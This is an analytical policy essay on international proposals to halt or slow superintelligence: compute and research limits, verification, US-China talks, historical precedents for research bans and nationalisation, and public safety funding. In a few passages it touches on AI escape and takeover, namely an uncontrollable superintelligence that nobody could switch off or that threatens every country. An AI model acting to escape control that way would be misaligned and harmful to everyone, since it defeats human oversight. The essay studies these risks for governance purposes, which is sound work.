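To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Officials would track new chips from the factory, which is easier because so few companies make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to check whether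 the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace many inspections.

Rough arithmetic shows why the treaty would set the limit at 16 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, so 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore break the treaty only very slowly. The data centre in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could in theory reach 10²⁴ in about 11 minutes. No real training run would use so many chips so efficiently, but a large site could clearly pass that threshold between annual inspections, or even weekly ones. Someone might also link a hundred small clusters over the internet, at a cost of about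 $50 million, and reach 10²⁴ in a week if slow connections did not hold them back.

Even with limits on chips, researchers could find ways to get more from the chips the treaty allowed. The coalition would therefore restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues point to earlier restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that every medium-sized training run used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Specialised research, such as work on self-driving cars, would remain legal.

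Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If a government was building superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have built a record of success over several years and other conditions are met, such as strong controls on misuse.

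### What could defeat the treaty

The treaty's most serious weakness is that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The 16 chips that would now take two years to train it could then do so in a week. Consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough too. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

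Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Another discovery on that scale, or a completely different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The treaty would therefore depend on the research ban, which is much harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a training run uses electricity and occupies a building, while a researcher can develop an idea without leaving physical evidence. Compute limits would help a little, because researchers often have to test an idea at large scale to learn whether it works. Nobody knows how much of the threefold annual improvement would continue without such tests.

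Scher and colleagues published their plan when AI systems did less of the research, and they warned that waiting would make the plan harder to carry out. They wrote that if a model that could substantially automate AI development already existed, limits on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require more invasive monitoring. Claude's share of Anthropic's programming suggests that such a model may be close. A halt agreed in 2027 might therefore have to restrict models that the original plan would have left alone.

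The right limits are also uncertain because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A model trained at the limit in a few years would also be more capable than one trained at the same limit today. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal, describes its thresholds as best guesses that need further study. It suggests leaving such details out of the treaty, as governments did with nuclear inspections. That would make the limits easier to tighten, but also to relax.

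Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal has other drawbacks. Verification might leak commercial and military secrets, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They weigh this risk of abuse against the alternative, in which they think between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They also admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of these measures.

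### Slowing down instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants AI to keep advancing, but much more slowly. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement of *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

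In the new scenario, the two governments ban runaway RSI and verify each other's compliance. Several companies in several countries then build more capable systems gradually and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the scenario's six authors, wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their safety work (Axios' *First look*). Increasingly well-aligned systems help with further alignment research, and people eventually hand control to them once they are certain it is safe, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. The deal also includes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which is meant to keep progress reversible.

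Even this slower path would transform society. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that economic growth would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A would therefore do little for someone who wants a pause mainly to protect jobs.

The choice between slowing and stopping depends largely on whether AI systems somewhat more capable than today's can help solve alignment before they become dangerous themselves. A complete halt would give up the best available research tool if they can, but a slow advance would only delay disaster if they can't. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can, arguing that early human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Slowing down would give people more time to notice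 warning signs, but it would work only if those signs appeared before the danger did.

A slowdown is not much easier to enforce than a halt. Under a halt, any large new training run would be a violation, but under a slowdown inspectors would have to distinguish permitted progress from forbidden progress at the frontier, where the systems are largest and least understood. A slowdown would, however, let companies keep improving their products, which would give them and their governments less reason to break the agreement. *AI 2040* lists the failure of the initial treaty, and verification research that proves harder than expected, among the ways its plan could go wrong.

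### Evasion, stockpiled chips and proof of safety

Research could move abroad or underground. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. For the same reason, the blogger Scott Alexander, who played a small part in *AI 2040*, makes a joint system with China the "linchpin" of the plan in *Introducing Plan A*.

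In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne asks Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He thinks governments share an interest in this because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten all of them. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but Google could move the work to California, so the ban would be useful mainly as an example to other governments.

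A state-backed secret project is more worrying than a company that relocates. It would need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and skilled researchers, all of which leave traces. But a government could protect it from inspectors and might have hidden chips before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear as governments recognised the stakes. They add that world leaders might have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

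A pause could also be dangerous if it stopped large training runs but not chip production, because companies would stockpile chips. If their stocks kept pace with the fivefold annual growth in training compute, their first training runs after a two-year pause could be 25 times larger than the last ones before it. Their models would then gain in one step abilities that would otherwise have developed gradually, and the companies would have less chance to notice problems along the way.

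Regulators could reduce this danger by raising the limit in small steps after the pause, and companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. Neither would help if the agreement collapsed suddenly. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips might allow a country to break out of the treaty before others could react. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing AI. Plan A leaves less unused capacity to release, because companies would keep training larger models throughout.

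Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argues that nobody can show superintelligence is safe unless some sanctioned body is allowed to build it. If he is right, a ban that lasts until safety is proved would either become permanent or lead to an official project with a monopoly, which would concentrate power just as a nationalised project would.

Ball's opponents can partly answer this objection. Researchers can learn a lot about alignment from existing models and small experiments, and repeated failure there would be a reason to keep the ban. Success would be less conclusive, because a method that works on a weaker system might fail on a much stronger one. Scher and colleagues come close to accepting Ball's point, since they suggest a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution" as one condition for lifting their restrictions. Plan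 A would divide the work among several supervised companies, which would avoid a monopoly but give more people access to the dangerous technology. The objection doesn't apply to the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence, but only because that ban is meant to be permanent.

### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

A halt or a verified slowdown would need the United States and China to cooperate far more than they do now. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the same week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban on superintelligence with Xi, and Khanna asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards" (Roll Call). Trump had told the United Nations a day earlier that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

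After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a way for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

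Neither government has announced a limit on training runs, a count of chips, inspections or a ban on superintelligence. "Human control" is vague, and an oral promise about military decisions would not stop either country from training a more powerful model. The incident channel may be more useful. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to increase trust, and a working channel for reporting accidents would belong in the first stage. Their full plan would require each government to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres.

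## What do earlier state takeovers and research bans show?

The United States made nuclear technology a state monopoly in 1946, and France nationalised its largest private banks and several industrial groups in 1982. Scientists and governments have also halted or restricted research on genes, viruses and encryption. None of these cases matches AI closely, but they show how much people knew when they acted, who obeyed, and why some restrictions did not last.

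### The American monopoly on atomic energy

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and a British committee concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the American work, which became the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and tested the first bomb in July 1945. The government owned the main plants, and companies such as DuPont ran them.

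When Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown that the technology was dangerous. The effects of its peaceful use were much less certain, and Congress wrote in the Act that they "cannot now be determined" and that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time.

The Act transferred the Army's plants to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. Nobody else could own a facility for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, unless it did research and was too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Today's proposals to limit training runs also depend on the size of an operation and ignore its purpose. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and had to pay previous holders just compensation. It could supply small quantities to researchers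 and hospitals. Companies could still run the plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections.

Congress controlled information as well as materials. "Restricted data" covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or generating nuclear power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because the rule applied even to a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home. Anyone who passed it on to help another country could go to prison for 20 years, and a spy who meant to harm the United States could be executed. The FBI investigated the character, associations and loyalty of people who wanted access. According to the Nuclear Museum, the security rules eventually led to investigations of several prominent scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory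 at Los Alamos.

A history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. The courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Aaron Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that other courts do not have to follow the judge's ruling.

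Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly for long. Spies had passed details of the bomb to Moscow before the Act was passed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The reference article *Atomic Energy Acts* links the change of mood in Washington to the Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence and allowed the government to share more information with allies. The government kept ownership of the reactor fuel until 1964, and it still has its domestic monopoly on nuclear weapons.

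The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as make it safe, and Congress abolished it in 1974 partly to separate the two jobs. In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (2023), James Erwin uses the Commission as a warning, arguing that it put weapons ahead of cheap electricity and lied to the public about its bomb tests. The conflict between promotion and safety was real, and a state-owned AI developer could easily have the same one. Erwin's claim that nuclear power could have cut the cost of electricity to almost nothing is much weaker, because reactors are expensive to build whoever owns them.

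The government's control over plants and materials lasted far longer than its control over knowledge. Control over plants and materials was also unusually easy to establish, because the government had paid for nearly the whole industry and already owned it. A president who wanted to nationalise Anthropic would first have to acquire the company from its shareholders.

### The French nationalisations of 1982

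France took large companies from private owners. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the presidency in May 1981, at a bad time for French industry. Industrial investment fell by about 2% a year between 1974 and 1980, and industry lost 624,000 jobs between 1975 and 1980, according to the Institut François Mitterrand's *Les années décisives* (2022).

The Socialists blamed the financial markets for supplying too little capital, judging risks badly and failing to supervise managers. But they did not compare nationalisation with milder remedies. *Les privatisations en France* (Encaoua and Santini, 1989) explains that the governing coalition's election promises had already ruled out every other form of state control. Alain Boublil, who had advised Mitterrand, later called the policy a concession to the Communist Party, which in return accepted that France would stay in NATO and the European Community.

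France's Parliament voted in December 1981 to nationalise five industrial groups, 36 banks and two finance companies. Opposition members challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews legislation. In its *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982*, the Conseil accepted Parliament's view that nationalisation was necessary to fight the economic crisis, because it saw no "manifest error" in that judgement. It was much stricter about compensation, which the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 requires to be "just and prior", and it rejected the government's formula for calculating it.

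Within days, the government proposed a more generous formula, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1982). It took each company's best monthly average share price between October 1980 and March 1981, added the 1980 dividend, then increased the total by 14% for inflation. The owner of a share that had averaged 100 francs in its best month and paid a 5-franc dividend would therefore receive about 120 francs. The change raised the cost of buying the listed companies by more than a fifth, to 35.1 billion francs. Including the unlisted banks, the gross cost was between 41 and 43 billion francs, a little over 1% of France's annual output.

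Owners of the nationalised companies did fairly well. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that even under an earlier version of the compensation scheme, some shareholders would have received nearly twice what their shares were worth just before Mitterrand's election. The state paid them in bonds instead of cash, which let it spread the cost over many years. Vessillier, in *Financial aspects of nationalisations*, put the cost for 1983 at almost 10 billion francs and expected it to fall afterwards. The government did not nationalise banks that were mostly foreign-owned, because it feared disputes abroad.

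An American takeover would be much larger. Anthropic alone was worth more than 5% of American annual output on its first day of trading. The government could use bonds to delay the payments, but this would not lower the price.

Between 1982 and 1984, the French state put 20 billion francs of capital into the companies it had bought, compared with about 1.5 billion from their private shareholders between 1975 and 1981. At a 2022 conference held by the Institut François Mitterrand, the economist Lionel Zinsou said that the companies' accounts had recovered within three years. Another speaker, Louis Gallois, recalled that there had been no clear plan at first and that each ministry made its own demands. A third, François Morin, thought the attempt to give employees a real say had failed and had produced only state control, although Gallois noted that workers kept their seats on company boards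 after privatisation.

In France, state ownership lasted about as long as the government that supported it. The right won the parliamentary election of 1986 and listed 65 state companies to be sold by March 1991. By the end of 1987 the sales had raised 71 billion francs, net of costs. The stock market crash of October 1987 slowed the programme, and the Socialists halted it when they returned to power in 1988, but they did not take the companies back. In 1993 another conservative government announced 21 more sales, including Air France and Renault (Nundy, 1993, *Air France and Renault on new privatisation list*).

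The high resale prices are weak evidence that nationalisation worked, although Zinsou treats them as proof. The state had added capital, share prices had risen sharply in many countries, and some of the companies it sold, such as the bank Société Générale, had belonged to the state since the 1940s. Private ownership did not transform the companies either. Encaoua and Santini found that most of them made about the same profit in 1987 as in 1986, and that the finance minister still influenced them by choosing their core shareholders.

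The French case shows that a democracy can take over major companies, compensate the owners and reverse the decision a few years later. Nothing the companies made in the meantime prevented the reversal, but a state that owned the leading AI developer for four years might build a system that prevented the state from giving up ownership.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Nobody knew, and Berg postponed the experiment.

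In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The danger was conjectural, since no one had fallen ill. The group could not punish anyone, but as far as historians know, researchers complied.

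About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the halt. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those that might be more dangerous. Work that seemed harmless needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded in 1976, then relaxed them from 1978 as evidence grew that the work was safe.

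The halt lasted only seven months and covered a small part of biology, so it disrupted little research. The scientists who requested it wanted to do the experiments themselves, which made their request hard to dismiss as an attack on science. Everyone knew that a conference at Asilomar would soon review the halt. The conference is less helpful as a guide to harder disputes, because its organisers largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The episode shows that experts can agree to wait a few months for safety rules, which is much less than a ban on superintelligence would require.

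### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In the controversial kind, researchers make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year, then resumed it.

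In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. These accidents led the White House to stop new funding that October for gain-of-function work on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two severe diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials knew by then that researchers could make viruses more dangerous and that good laboratories made mistakes, but they had no reliable estimate of the chance of a pandemic.

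Scher stresses that this was only a pause in federal funding, though people often describe it as a ban on the research. A private foundation or a foreign government could still pay for the same experiment, and NIH allowed some of the affected projects to continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. The department went on to review only a handful.

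The argument returned after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, where a laboratory had received American money for coronavirus research. Officials said the work did not meet their definition of gain-of-function research, but critics said it plainly did. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials produced a stricter policy, and ended funding for such work in countries including China and Iran. More than ten years after the first pause, the government was still trying to define the research it wanted to stop. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence face a harder version of this problem, because there is no agreed example of it yet.

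### The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

Governments had much better evidence about biological weapons. Several countries had developed them, and Japan had used them in China in the 1930s and 1940s. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification.

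The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons under the cover of a civilian drug business. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

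In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not demand an inspection. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Countries then spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats.

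Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention seem to have complied with it, and no government now openly defends having biological weapons. But the Soviet Union violated the treaty on an enormous scale for almost two decades. From outside, a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, just as a forbidden AI experiment can look like a permitted one. The Soviet case therefore strongly supports the demand that an AI treaty include inspections, but it also gives reason to doubt that inspecting data centres alone would be enough.

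### Editing the human germline

A heritable edit changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a person's descendants inherit the change. This became practical after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. Early experiments on human embryos in China showed that it could cut in the wrong places. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be "irresponsible" to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

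National rules varied. Many European countries had already banned heritable changes under a 1997 convention. Congress blocked trials of such changes indirectly, by barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for them. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but no specific criminal penalty.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored the guidelines. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent an HIV-positive father from infecting his children, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for little benefit. A Chinese court found that he had used forged ethics documents, convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting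 edited embryos a specific crime.

The breach strengthened the restriction, since scientists condemned He almost unanimously and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. But the restriction did not protect the three children, because one person with modest resources could break it. A few foreign scientists had known of He's plans and did not report them to the authorities. A ban on dangerous AI might not survive a first violation as well if the violator built something that nobody could switch off. Restraint over genome editing may also face a harder test soon, because an American start-up, Preventive, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

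### Encryption and the *Bernstein* case

Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. A company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence, and officials usually allowed only weak versions. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages, and officials feared that strong encryption would stop them.

The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of its key. The usual export limit was 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. Each additional bit doubles the number, so 128 bits allow about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computing time on about 120 workstations to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. The limit left foreign customers with software that a determined student could break, so they turned to foreign suppliers who sold stronger encryption.

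The controls were also easy to evade. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread around the world over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters later published PGP's source code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

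Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program and an explanation of it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled for him. They reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence before publication was an unlawful restraint on speech. Scher notes that the court later withdrew this opinion, so it is not a strong precedent. The court had agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

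The lawsuit helped, but commerce probably mattered more. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, which foreigners could already get, and American software companies were losing sales. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable in 2026 relied on a similar power and had a quicker effect, because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers and could turn it off. If a developer had already published a model's weights, the government would be in the position it was in with PGP.

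*Bernstein* would offer AI companies limited help in court, because the judges confined their reasoning to source code, and programmers cannot read a model's weights as an explanation of anything. A rule against publishing papers on AI algorithms would raise the free-speech problem much more directly than a restriction on weights. A cap on the size of a training run would hardly raise the problem, since such a cap restricts what a company does with its machines.

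### What made restraint last?

| Case | Evidence at the time | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy monopoly, 1946 | Two bombs had destroyed cities | State ownership, inspection and prison | Private reactors from 1954; weapons monopoly continues |
| French nationalisations, 1982 | Industrial decline, but an untested remedy | Statute, with compensation | Sales began in 1986 |
| Recombinant DNA halt, 1974 | A plausible danger and no known injury | A request from leading scientists | Safety rules replaced it after seven months |
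| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Successful experiments and laboratory accidents | Loss of federal money | Ended in 2017; new suspension in 2025 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Past weapons programmes and wartime use | No inspections | In force, but the Soviet Union broke it for almost two decades |
| Limits on heritable genome editing, 2015 | Errors in edited embryos | National laws and professional disapproval | In force, with one known breach |
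| Encryption export controls, 1990s | A real threat to surveillance | Export licences | Mostly abandoned in 2000 |

The most burdensome measures were not always based on the best evidence. Congress had overwhelming evidence about the bomb, but the French government took over much of its country's economy on the basis of a theory about financial markets. Biologists halted their research on very little evidence, which was reasonable because the halt was short and easy to reverse.

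Some restrictions were much easier to enforce because the activity needed large facilities. A uranium enrichment plant in the 1940s covered many acres and used as much electricity as a city, while a secret biological laboratory could fit inside a drug factory. Training frontier AI also takes large facilities that are hard to hide, but most other work on it is easier to conceal. Facility size is also a less lasting constraint on AI than it was on uranium enrichment, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

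A small number of participants also helps, though less when one of them is a superpower that intends to cheat. Berg's group could reach most of the relevant laboratories with one letter. Scher counts only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, but this small number helps inspectors only while people, rather than AI systems, do most of the research. Scher suggests placing monitors inside AI companies, similar to the two resident government inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

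Commercial demand is the biggest difference between AI and the technologies that governments have restrained successfully. There was never much commercial demand for biological weapons, and controls on encryption collapsed once ordinary businesses needed it. Scher makes a similar comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. He puts the CFC market of the time at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock market value in 2025 at $4 trillion. These figures overstate the contrast because they compare a market's sales with a company's total value, but the AI industry's yearly capital spending alone is many times the size of the CFC market.

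The availability of substitutes also helped. Manufacturers found alternatives to CFCs, and Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can offer existing models and specialised AI as substitutes. These may satisfy many customers, but would not satisfy a government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power.

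Scientists mostly agreed about recombinant DNA and edited babies, but AI researchers are divided about superintelligence. Some of the most eminent have called for a prohibition, while others lead companies trying to build it. The people asking for restraint at Asilomar were also proposing to stop their own experiments. The nearest equivalent in AI is a much more conditional offer from Anthropic, which has said it would probably slow down if its competitors verifiably did too.

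Scher thinks AI would be easier to restrict than nuclear weapons in one respect. A nuclear weapon makes its owner stronger, but a misaligned superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to cheat than the Soviet Union had. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests that the US government does not believe it yet.

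A clear end condition matters mostly for temporary measures. The biologists knew when they would meet to review their halt. The 2015 summit on genome editing asked for broad agreement in society, but no one has said how to tell when that exists. The Statement on Superintelligence also leaves a gap, because it does not say who would judge whether its conditions had been met. A permanent ban, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, needs no end condition, but people must be willing to give up the technology for good.

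AI has few leading developers and, for now, large training sites that inspectors could find. But commercial demand for it is strong, and scientists do not agree. The people who draft a restriction decide whether it has a clear end.

### The trouble with famous cases

These cases are a biased sample because they are all well known for something dramatic. Historians have little to write about when officials quietly turn down a dangerous proposal and nobody revives it. Secret violations create the opposite bias. The Biological Weapons Convention looked more successful in 1985 than it was, because the Soviet Union was hiding its Biopreparat weapons programme, and someone may be secretly violating a restriction that looks successful today.

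Writers also choose the cases that suit them. Scher collects precedents to show that an AI treaty would not be absurd, and acknowledges that they do not show it would be easy. Erwin cites Samuel Langley, whose government-funded flying machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A supporter of a national project could cite the Apollo programme in reply, but neither case would help much in predicting whether the next attempt would succeed.

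Counting the successes and failures in the table would therefore give a misleading estimate of how often restraint works. A fairer test would list the technologies that people had seriously proposed to restrict, regardless of outcome, and then track what happened to each. Even that test would miss violations that nobody has discovered.

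## Could publicly funded safety research make a takeover or a ban unnecessary?

People propose to ban superintelligence largely because nobody knows how to make it safe. If researchers solved that problem, most of the case for a ban would disappear, along with one of the arguments for a takeover. Funding research is much less disruptive than either, and a government can cancel a grant far more easily than it can return a company to its shareholders. But it is unclear whether the research would make AI safe enough in time.

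### Why companies may spend too little

Safety research is partly a public good, in the economic sense that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would reduce the risk from AI by an amount worth $1 billion to the world. The company that pays for it might gain only $50 million of that, while its competitors could use the results for free. The company would then lose $50 million, even though the project's total benefit is ten times its cost.

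Companies also bear only a small part of the harm if their AI causes a catastrophe. Shareholders are liable for no more than they invested, and everyone else's losses could be far larger.

Governments have a similar problem, because each would prefer another to pay for alignment research. Britain, for example, has less than 1% of the world's people, so nearly all the benefit of the research it funds goes to people in other countries.

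The argument has limits, because competition already gives companies a reason to fix misbehaviour that customers notice. Underfunding is probably worst for work on dangers that are years away or that customers would never see. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*), but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

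### What governments pay for now

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is the best-known public programme and tests frontier models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting technical experts who could earn more elsewhere. In October 2026 the government allocated it £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

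The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025 with support from other governments, companies and charities. The first round gave more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them in the first place.

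A second British programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research that may well fail. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. A proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, which may leave out the cause of a failure.

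The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. It does not fund much alignment research.

These are small sums by the industry's standards. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, it would spend as much as the AI Security Institute's £120 million in about 28 hours, and as much as the Alignment Project's first round in about six. Public money on this scale can support many mathematicians and computer scientists, but it can't pay for many experiments on frontier models, so governments depend on the companies for those. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British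 biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million between them, all of it in compute, model access and technical help.

### How a 1% risk becomes a sum of money

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure that lowers each person's risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would save one life on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes what people will pay to reduce small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

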